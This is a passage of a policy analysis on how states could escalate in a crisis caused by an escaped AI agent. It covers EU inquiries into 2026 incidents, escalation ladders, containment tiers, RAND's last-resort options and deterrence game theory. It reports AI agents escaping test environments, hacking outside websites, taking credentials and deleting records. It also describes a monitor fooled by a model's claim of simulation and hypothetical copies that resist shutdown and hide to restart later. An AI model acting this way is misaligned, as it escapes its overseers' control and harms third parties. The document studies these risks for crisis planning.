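The European Commission moved from conversations to formal requests. On July 31 its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later the Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models. In September it confirmed that it was looking into another incident, an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had ignored instructions in May and taken control of a German website (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). OpenAI had filed a report about the incident.

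In October, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By early December the inquiry was close to a decision. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

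It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that no obvious reporting deadline applies if a model misbehaves without demonstrable harm, and that the relevant duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. As with California's rule on stolen weights, the legal duty to report may begin too late to provide a warning.

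The Commission was still deciding whether to open a case more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone modeling the first week of a crisis should therefore not assume that a regulator will supply the facts.

### Thought experiment: the victim is a ministry in a rival state

This hypothetical keeps the dates of the OpenAI incident but replaces Hugging Face with the health ministry of a state that regards the United States as an adversary. As in the real incident, the agents take credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data.

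By July 13, the ministry has shut the intruder out. It does not know which model attacked it, but its records contain the name of an American company's server. Hugging Face could compare such a clue with OpenAI's evidence, but the ministry's security service might well see the clue as a sign of an American operation and keep it secret while investigating. If the service also kept the whole attack secret, OpenAI would have no public report on July 16 to connect with its own findings.

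On July 20, OpenAI finds the ministry's credentials among the agents' files. Its staff must decide whom to tell, and they may prefer to speak to their lawyers and the US government before contacting a hostile state. The Australian case suggests that even a warning to a friendly government can take days to reach the right agency. If the rival were China, the ministry could not use the US-China incident channel, because the two governments did not agree on it until September 2026. Until OpenAI speaks to Washington, American officials can truthfully deny an attack but cannot explain what happened.

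OpenAI's full account might not calm the ministry. It would confirm that an American company had built an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, switched off some of its safeguards and let a suspicious run continue on June 27. It would also show that OpenAI had removed files the agents left on an outside service. OpenAI took steps to preserve this evidence, but the ministry would have only the company's statement to confirm that. Anthropic, Meta and Google then admit to similar intrusions. A shared contractor explains several of them, but a suspicious analyst might still see a coordinated program.

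None of this makes a military response likely. States have long put up with espionage, and the ministry would probably treat the incident as that. The danger would be greater if the two states were already in a crisis, or if the agents had reached a system such as the controls of a power grid, where an intrusion could look like preparation for an attack. In either case, a week without an explanation would be long enough for a state to make a bad decision.

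### How far the delays carry over

The OpenAI case involved two American companies that already did business with each other. Both wanted to find the cause, and neither had a reason to suspect the other of an act of war. Two rival governments would therefore probably need longer than the week it took to attribute the attack after Hugging Face detected it.

Investigators found no evidence of hostile intent in these cases. OpenAI concluded that its agents were trying to solve their test, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. A thief, or a system that avoids detection, could stay hidden for longer. The damage was also small, although one Claude model deleted records. Greater damage, such as ports shutting down, could shorten the delays because it would attract attention at once and bring in more investigators. But waiting for their findings would also do more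 harm.

The sample is also biased because it leaves out undiscovered intrusions, whose delays nobody can measure. Monitoring has also changed, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. However, another new monitor would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

These dates support the running case's assumption that a laboratory could overlook its model's escape for about ten days, but the assumption that it finds the missing weights by hour 24 looks optimistic. OpenAI took four days to connect its agents with an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and it did so only after an unrelated alert. A designer could therefore run the case twice more, with the laboratory discovering the loss on day 4 and then several weeks later (both illustrative). In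 the day-4 version, A's government spends the first days of the crisis denying an attack without knowing that any weights are missing.

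## Building an escalation ladder for an AI crisis

The running case covers what the agent did and what each government knows about it, but not yet the moves the governments could make. No standard list of moves exists for an AI crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open which options to add to the escalation ladder and how countries could communicate their ladders to each other. More than half of Kahn's 44 rungs concern nuclear war, and he had no reason to include moves against a machine that nobody commands.

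### Putting the moves in order

A designer can place a move on the ladder by asking how much damage it does to the other state, whether anyone can undo it, how visible it is, and whether it happens on the other state's territory without permission. Visibility matters because a government can quietly ignore a secret intrusion but may feel bound to answer a public one.

These criteria often conflict. Sanctions may cost the target billions, yet states impose them openly without starting a war. Secretly reading files on a foreign server crosses a border, though it may do the target no damage. The ladder below ranks moves mainly by whether they disable or destroy something on the other state's territory, and uses the other criteria to settle close cases. A military alert destroys nothing, but it ranks fairly high because it leaves less to do before war can begin.

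| Rung | Move | Where it takes place | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer shuts down the model and cancels its accounts | Developer's own systems | AI system |
| 2 | A government orders companies to disconnect servers that host the agent | Own territory | AI system |
| 3 | A government shuts down part of its own networks or data centers | Own territory | AI system |
| 4 | Public accusation | Own territory | State |
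| 5 | Demand to inspect the laboratory and its records | Own territory, until inspectors travel | Both |
| 6 | Expulsion of diplomats, sanctions | Own territory | State |
| 7 | Secret entry into foreign servers to watch the agent | Abroad | Both |
| 8 | Military alert | Own territory | State |
| 9 | Disabling foreign servers that host the agent | Abroad | Both |
| 10 | Covert sabotage of the other state's AI laboratories | Abroad | Both |
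| 11 | Cyberattack on the power supply of a foreign data center | Abroad | Both |
| 12 | Air or missile strike on a data center | Abroad | Both |
| 13 | Conventional war | Abroad and at home | State |
| 14 | Nuclear use, including explosions at high altitude to disable electronics | Abroad | Both |

The ladder has four thresholds. Between rungs 3 and 4, a technical emergency becomes a dispute between states. At rung 9, one state starts disabling machines on another's territory. Open armed force begins at rung 12 and nuclear use at rung 14. The two governments may not recognize the same thresholds. For example, B might see little difference between rungs 7 and 9 if it disables only the agent's machines.

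The ladder leaves out private warnings and telephone calls because governments can make them at any point. The rungs are numbered only to show their order, so rung 10 is not twice as severe as rung 5. A state can also skip rungs, for example by disabling foreign servers without putting its forces on alert.

The order, the thresholds, and rungs 5, 9 and 11 were constructed for the running case, and no published ladder supports them. Rungs 1 to 3 adapt containment measures that Gruetzemacher proposed. Public accusations have precedents, such as the American agencies' advisory about Chinese AI companies. The military alert and both kinds of war come from Kahn. Rungs 7, 10 and 12 adapt steps that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists for disabling a rival's AI project.

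Sanctions and expulsions are common responses to cyber operations. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021), a study of the international law on such responses, gives two examples. The Obama administration expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, and in 2020 the Council of the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organizations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses like these if someone steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. It suggests a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific version for the public. The vagueness may help deter theft, but in an AI crisis the other government would not know which rung comes next.

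Strikes on data centers now have a precedent too. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage disrupted banking and other civilian services in the region. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because of its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Observers can thus disagree about intent even when they know whose weapon did the damage. These strikes took place during an armed conflict, so they are limited evidence of how a state would react to one in peacetime.

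### Containment and coercion

The moves in the table belong to two ladders. A state climbs the containment ladder until the AI system stops, and the coercion ladder until the other government changes its behavior. Seven of the 14 rungs are on both ladders, and an outsider cannot easily tell which one the acting state believes it is climbing.

A coercive threat works only if the target knows what the other side wants, believes that worse will follow if it refuses, and has time to give in. By contrast, containing an AI agent that can copy itself may require hitting every known server at once, without warning, and continuing until nobody can find another copy. A government that sees this happening on its territory could easily mistake the operation for a surprise attack meant to disarm it.

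Concessions do not end containment either. Even if A apologized, opened its laboratory to inspectors and offered compensation, B would still have a reason to disable servers while copies of the model were running. A might then suspect that B had wanted something else all along. Threatening A achieves little if A cannot stop the copies, and threatening the AI itself may achieve nothing. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that deterrence needs an adversary who can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change course to avoid punishment. They doubt that a highly capable AI outside human control would respond this way.

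A move can also be mild on one ladder and severe on the other. If A shuts down half of its own networks, it takes drastic action against the agent without coercing anyone. If B disables a few dozen rented machines in A, it takes a small technical measure but commits a serious act against another state. Gruetzemacher, who borrows the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy, writes that the ladder here is less about signaling than about proportionality and who must authorize each step. That holds within one country, but once a measure reaches another state's machines, that state will look for a signal in it, whether or not anyone meant to send one.

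International law makes a similar distinction. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that press a state to stop breaking the law, so the victim must first show that a state is responsible. The plea of necessity instead addresses a danger whatever its source. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that it can excuse a breach of another state's rights even if that state had nothing to do with the danger, which makes it the natural legal argument for containing an uncontrolled agent. It has strict conditions:

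- The danger to an essential interest must be grave and imminent.
- The act must be the only way to protect that interest.
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state, even if the victim's own interest is far more important.
- The victim must not have contributed to the situation.

State B could probably meet the first condition. Arimatsu and Schmitt think key ports would likely qualify as an essential interest for a country that gets its basic supplies mainly by sea, and the Dutch government has said the same of banking. The second condition is harder to meet, because if A is willing and able to disconnect the servers, B is not allowed to do it without A's consent. B therefore has a legal reason to ask A first, although asking could delay its response.

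A's answer can also move the dispute from one ladder to the other. Many states accept a duty of due diligence, under which a government must do what it feasibly can to stop seriously harmful cyber operations from its territory. If A could disconnect the servers but refused, B could argue that A had broken the law and take countermeasures. Israel, among others, disputes that this duty applies to cyber operations. Experts also disagree about whether necessity can ever justify the use of force, so B should not expect a legal argument to determine how A interprets B's actions.

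### Example: State B disables servers in State A

This episode adds one move to the running case, and its numbers are illustrative. At hour 30, B's military cyber unit breaks into a commercial data center in A and shuts down 40 rented servers running copies of the model. It wipes their disks so that nobody can restart the copies. The wipe also takes a regional hospital's appointment records, stored on the same disks, offline for five hours. B has not contacted A, because it does not know whether A ordered the attack on its ports and fears that asking A to shut down the copies would give A time to move them.

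| Feature of the operation | How B sees it | How A may see it |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | The agent could have copied itself elsewhere | A surprise attack |
| A military unit carried it out | Only this unit had the necessary skills | B's armed forces attacked A |
| The unit wiped the disks | Nobody can restart the copies | B destroyed the evidence |
| The hospital lost its records for a time | A regrettable side effect, smaller than B's own losses | An attack on civilians |
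| B stopped after 40 servers | Proof of restraint | A test before a larger attack |

B's leaders see this as containment because they attacked only the machines that were attacking them. They may even expect A's government to be relieved.

A's government learned six hours earlier that its laboratory's most valuable model was missing, and it suspects theft. It now finds B's military inside a data center where copies of the model were running. B may have been defending itself, or it may have stolen the weights, lost control of them, and then wiped the disks to hide its role. A could also see the operation as retaliation, or as reconnaissance for an attack on its other data centers. The data on those disks might have helped A choose among these explanations.

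Suppose A responds by disabling the computers from which B's unit operated. A considers this a measured reply in kind. But A appears to B to be protecting the agent, so B thinks it more likely that A ordered the original attack. B also has a reason to continue its operation, because copies of the agent are still running in three other countries. Each government has escalated inadvertently.

A model can represent A's reading with a probability. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to the explanation that B wanted only to stop the agent. On an illustrative severity scale from 0 to 100, A rates genuine containment at 20 and a hostile attack at 80. The expected severity of B's act is then

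20*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 60*p*.

If A retaliates against any act with an expected severity above 40, it will hold back only if *p* is at least two-thirds. At *p* = 0.5, the expected severity is 50, so A retaliates against an operation that B considers defensive. This is why two governments can agree on every physical fact and still place the same act on different rungs. The calculation requires separate severity scores because the rung numbers only rank acts.

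B could have changed these readings. Disconnecting the servers without wiping them could have preserved the evidence and the hospital's records, but the agent might have found a way to restart. If B had asked and A had agreed, A could have ordered the hosting company to disconnect the same 40 machines. The technical result would have been much the same, but the move would have been on rung 2 instead of rung 9.

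### Response tiers for loss of control

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, describes the containment ladder in more detail. It covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt the infrastructure that both people and AI systems depend on, and it proposes different measures for adversarial and accidental loss of control.

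| Class | Adversarial: the AI works against human control | Accidental: control fails for systemic reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little or no restriction of critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve |
| 1: substantial restriction | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing |
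| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, cutting cross-border connections |

The circuit breakers for accidental incidents allow a quick restart once people find the fault. The graduated steps for adversarial incidents need approval from progressively higher authorities, and each step stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would be so destructive. Any automatic measure that reaches across a border also raises the problem of authority delegated in advance.

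These terms can confuse a discussion between governments. If the copies in the running case actively resist shutdown, Gruetzemacher would call the incident adversarial. A would still consider it accidental, because no one in authority intended it. If A says it faces "an adversarial incident", that could sound like an admission that an enemy is behind it, so officials should say whether the adversary is the machine or a state.

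For adversarial incidents, the framework considers how capable the system is and how deeply it has entrenched itself. A system that scores low on both is a nuisance. Many weak copies spread across ordinary devices form a swarm that is hard to eradicate, and a capable, well-entrenched system is the worst case. The running case best fits what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, in which a capable model has recently escaped but still depends on a few identifiable servers. This window may be short, so B has a strong reason to hurry.

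Stopping the copies is also only the first step. Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralization, which means removing the threat so that it does not return when the restrictions end. An adversarial system might hide pieces of its weights on consumer devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people seem less vigilant. If B took this possibility seriously, it might keep foreign servers offline for weeks. A would find such a long operation harder to accept as an emergency measure.

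The framework suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. In a crisis between states, the measures could also provoke the state whose machines they affect. Suppose disabling A's servers would do $10 million of damage and carry a 1 percent chance of a conflict costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the conflict is $1 billion, a hundred times the direct damage and equal to five days of B's losses. Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves geopolitics aside, so the classes do not include this cost. A crisis model has to include it, even if nobody knows the right probability.

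The response classes also should not be set automatically by the warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose, since a single escaped model could require a Class 1 response while the general warning level is still low. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, so a delayed response could come too late.

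### RAND's assessment of last-resort measures

Targeted shutdowns might not be enough against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. This scenario is far more extreme than the running case.

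The first measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead exploding high above the Earth produces the pulse, which induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach more than a million square kilometers, but it exceeds 75 percent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers.

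Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centers may offer similar protection. Power grids are more vulnerable, so the pulse could cut off the AI's electricity, but people would lose power too. Vermeer considers the measure viable only if the target electronics would fail, enough suitable weapons were available, the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to respond, and other nuclear powers would not retaliate. All four conditions may be extremely unlikely to hold at once.

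The last condition is the most important for a crisis between states. Without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, the operation would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and even partner nations might respond in kind. Other nuclear-armed states would detect missile launches and lose electricity and communications, as they might expect at the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. The damage to communications could keep an explanation from reaching them, and the necessary gaps between explosions would give them time to retaliate before the operation was complete. Kahn thought an opponent might accept one small nuclear explosion as an accident, but nobody could accept 150 explosions as accidental.

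The second measure is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its root servers, nine of them with headquarters on US territory, so this method looks more manageable. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored copies expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
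- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Complete disconnection is practically impossible, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links.

At best, all three methods would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. A prolonged shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. The second method is an odd case for the ladder because the US government could give most of the orders to organizations at home, as on rung 3, and would need control of only three more, in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Yet the shutdown would severely harm countries that had no say in it.

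The third measure is to use AI against AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find the system and delete it. These tools would do less damage than the other measures and seem more likely to work, but they were still speculative when Vermeer wrote. A hunter would need to be independent enough to defeat its target yet remain under human control, which may be impossible. However, the hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly for neutralization, after other measures had contained the system.

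The hacking incidents of 2026 make a capable hunter easier to imagine, but they also show how an agent can leave the environment its operators meant it to stay in. In a crisis between A and B, a self-spreading hunter would enter computers in many countries without permission. Its intrusion would count as rung 9 in each country, and a government that caught it might be unable to tell it from the agent it was hunting.

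Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools offers a reliable solution and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning joint responses before a crisis. Modelers should therefore not give players a move at the top of the containment ladder that is certain to end the incident. A state that reaches rung 14 might start a nuclear war and still fail to stop the AI.

### Can AI make a crisis skip rungs?

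Generous and colleagues argue that AI could escalate a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the rungs of the traditional escalation ladder. They cite Hersman's work on wormhole escalation and add that nobody knows where states' red lines for AI lie, or how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. Their argument is plausible but brief, and they give no example of AI escalating a crisis in this way.

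The running case offers some support, because B's ports stop at hour 0, before either government has acted. The damage is comparable to what a cyberattack on rung 11 might do, yet neither side has climbed the ten rungs below it. B's leaders must choose their first response while their country is already suffering serious harm, and the mild options may look inadequate. If they believe that the agent will soon spread out of reach, they may go directly to disabling foreign servers.

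*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence about the effect of time pressure. In its simulation, three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, using a 30-option ladder adapted from Kahn's. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne also reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This suggests that a fixed time limit can change which rungs a player considers, but a small number of games between AI models is weak evidence about human leaders.

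The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that a crisis will pass through the rungs in order and leave time to stop it. But Kahn did not intend the ladder as a forecast, and it remains useful as a list of options even when a state skips some of them. For each skipped rung, analysts can ask what would have made it available. In the running case, A could not order the servers disconnected at hour 0 because its laboratory had not yet noticed that the model was missing. Earlier detection would have made rung 2 possible. B skipped the demand for an inspection because it had no quick way to make one and no reason to expect an honest answer.

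A designer can also use the ladder to find disagreements before a crisis. The designer writes the 14 moves on cards and asks two groups, one that knows A's government and one that knows B's, to sort them separately. The cards should carry no numbers, so that the designer's order does not influence theirs. Payne similarly gave the models only verbal descriptions of the options. If B's group places "disable foreign servers that host the agent" next to a public accusation, while A's group places it next to an air strike, the designer has found a likely point of inadvertent escalation.

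## When acting first looks better than waiting

State B disabled servers in State A at hour 30 because it feared that asking for help would give A time to move the copies. Another government with the same evidence might have waited. The choice depends on how likely B thinks an attack by A is, and on what B would lose by acting when A would not have attacked or by waiting when A would. A small game shows how these beliefs and losses combine.

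### The first-strike game

Suppose two governments each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to strike or wait. A strike means disabling or destroying computers on the other's territory, which is rung 9 or higher on the ladder. The table gives one government's losses relative to the outcome in which both wait. The other government faces the same losses.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
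|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | *L* |
| **Strike** | *c* | *m* |

The loss *c* comes from attacking a state that was not going to attack. It includes lost trust, possible retaliation later and the end of any help with the agent. *L* is a government's loss if it waits while the other side strikes, and *m* is its loss if both strike.

Let *p* be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the other side will strike. Its expected loss is *pL* if it waits and *pm* + (1 − *p*)*c* if it strikes. Striking is better when

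*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c* < *pL*.

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *c* < *p*(*c* + *L* − *m*), so the government should strike when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L* − *m*).

Fear of attack can justify a strike only if *L* is greater than *m*, meaning that a government suffers less from the other side's attack if it has struck too, perhaps because it has disabled some of the attacker's machines. Otherwise, no value of *p* makes striking the better choice. If *L* is greater than *m* and *c* is zero, the slightest fear of attack is enough to justify a strike.

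The next table works through three cases with illustrative numbers.

| Case | *c* | *L* | *m* | Strike if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1/3 |
| Copies of the model survive the strike | 40 | 100 | 60 | 1/2 |
| Copies survive, and the government fears permanent defeat | 40 | 160 | 60 | 2/7 |

In the starting case, a government that puts the chance of attack at 40 percent expects to lose 40 by waiting and 36 by striking, so it strikes. At 20 percent it expects to lose 20 by waiting and 28 by striking, so it waits.

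In the second case, B's strike fails to end the danger. B disables the servers in A, but copies in three other countries keep running, and B has attacked the government best placed to help. This risk makes B more cautious. If surviving copies also make the outcome worse when both sides strike, so that *m* rises to 80, B should wait unless *p* exceeds 2/3. The pressure to strike is therefore greatest early on, when one operation might still disable every copy but B knows least.

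In the third case, B believes that an attack by A could cripple its AI industry for good, because A's systems would keep improving while B rebuilt. This fear outweighs the caution that surviving copies produced. If a strike could catch every copy, so that *c* was still 20, the break-even chance would be only 1/6. The belief has this effect whether or not it is true, so politicians who say that a country can never recover from losing the AI race may make their own country less safe.

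### How a small fear can grow

In this game, which game theorists call an assurance game, it is stable for both governments to wait and also stable for both to strike, because each wants to do what it expects the other to do. The numbers also illustrate how Schelling's "multiplier" can work.

Suppose each government sees a 20 percent chance that hard-liners run the other side and will strike whatever happens. An ordinary government would wait, because it strikes only if the chance of being attacked is above 1/3. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the other side is unusually afraid of permanent defeat, with *c* = 20 and *L* = 160. A government of that type strikes if the chance is above 1/6, so the 20 percent chance of hard-liners is enough to make it strike. An ordinary government then faces a 40 percent chance of attack and strikes too, so every type of government attacks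 even though the chance of hard-liners is only 20 percent.

If *c* is 40 instead of 20, the frightened government strikes only above 2/7, or about 29 percent, so it waits. The ordinary government waits too. Making a strike less attractive can therefore stop the process even if it doesn't change the hard-liners.

### When waiting has a price

The game assumes that all will be well if nobody strikes. In the running case, B's losses grow every day and the agent may be spreading. Let *w* be the loss to B if both governments wait. As long as *w* is smaller than *c*, striking is better when

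*p* > (*c* − *w*) / (*c* − *w* + *L* − *m*).

With the starting numbers and *w* = 10, the break-even chance falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If *w* is greater than *c*, B does better by striking even if B is certain that A will not.

Strategists distinguish preemption, which means attacking because the other side seems about to attack, from prevention, which means attacking because waiting would leave one worse off later. In this model, *p* drives preemption and *w* drives prevention. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both.

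A large *w* can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If *w* lies between *c* and *m*, each side prefers to strike whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable.

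An analyst should find out early which of the two games the governments are playing. In an assurance game, a believable telephone call may be enough to prevent a strike, because each side is content to wait if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government will strike even if it fully believes the call, so preventing a strike requires changing the losses the governments face.

The model allows each government only two moves, but governments can choose from the whole escalation ladder. It also leaves out the sequence of moves, so it misses that A's estimate of *p* rises if A sees B preparing. It treats each government as a single decision-maker, although an agency may act without its leaders' approval, and it assumes that B can tell whether A has already attacked.

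### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument about striking first against AI concerns attacking a rival's project before any AI has escaped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten such attacks to protect themselves, without any international agreement. In an earlier op-ed in TIME (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using attacks to enforce an agreement. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

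Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that states will disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it is complete. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that rivals could not match, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Because either outcome would threaten their survival, the rivals will not wait to find out which occurs. A state that expects its project to be disabled has little reason to make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

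The attacks would begin quietly and become more severe if they failed:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers secretly degrade the training of a model.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The attacker visibly disrupts a data center, for example through its cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical strikes on data centers.**
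5. **Broader hostilities.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research and development without people. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming, and human oversight would be at its weakest.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will behave this way by default, and they want governments to make it safer by clarifying the steps of escalation in advance, building data centers away from cities and agreeing on inspections. A critic can accept either the forecast or the recommendation and reject the other.

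### Could a rival see the danger in time?

In 1949, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior US officials still did not want to believe that the American monopoly was over. Iskander Rehman of RAND recounts this in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* and doubts that any equivalent of those filters will exist for superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes.

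Inspections could help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay that gives his own views and not the institute's, David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish a step that it cannot detect without them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Frontier projects need enormous data centers that give off a lot of heat, and states could add chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections.

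Data centers are hard to hide, but satellite images do not show what the models inside them can do. In July 2026, OpenAI needed more than a week to realize what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, even though it had the logs. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. MAIM did not create this problem, but a government deciding whether to bomb a target would still have to rely on this limited intelligence.

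### Red lines and salami slices

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* finds no equivalent in AI development. A state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The MIRI essay adds that a model trained to be better at ordinary programming may also become better at AI research, and that its abilities can grow after training in ways its developers did not foresee. A red line at fully automated research would also come very late, leaving little room for error.

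Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AIs designing their successors without people is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines anyway. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold even though it is vague. Talks can make the lines clearer over time. If talks fail, early and limited sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

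They are right that a vague threat can deter, but it works best when the forbidden act is rare and unmistakable, like blacking out a country's power grid. AI companies improve their models all the time, and a government that doesn't know which improvement will provoke an attack may expect one at any moment. That expectation raises *p* in the first-strike game. Sabotage is also easy to misread. When B wiped 40 servers to contain the agent, A had good reasons to think B was preparing a larger attack.

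The MIRI essay proposes drawing lines earlier, around advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can observe these more easily. The major drawback is that such a limit would also hold back many useful and harmless systems.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Developers can repair much of the damage that sabotage does. The MIRI essay notes that they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has seen the United States and China sabotage each other in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. The sabotage slowed both projects but never stopped either, even when players used physical strikes, though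 he acknowledges that the sample is small.

Critics at RAND think the military problem is worse. Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make this case in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

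The three also question whether the threat gives a rival any reason to stop, since it would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose the rival values its project at 100. If it continues, sabotage destroys the project with probability 0.7 and causes other damage of 20 either way. The expected loss is 0.7 × 100 + 20 = 90, so the rival continues rather than lose 100 by stopping. The attacker could deter it by raising the other damage above 30 or the probability of destroying the project above 0.8.

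Raising the other damage means moving from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the state suffer for trying. Abecassis expects MAIM to be pushed toward punishment, with threats against targets unrelated to AI, and he considers this more likely to escalate. A gentler solution is for the threatening state to offer to halt its own project too. The other state may then lose only 80 by stopping, which would make stopping better than continuing.

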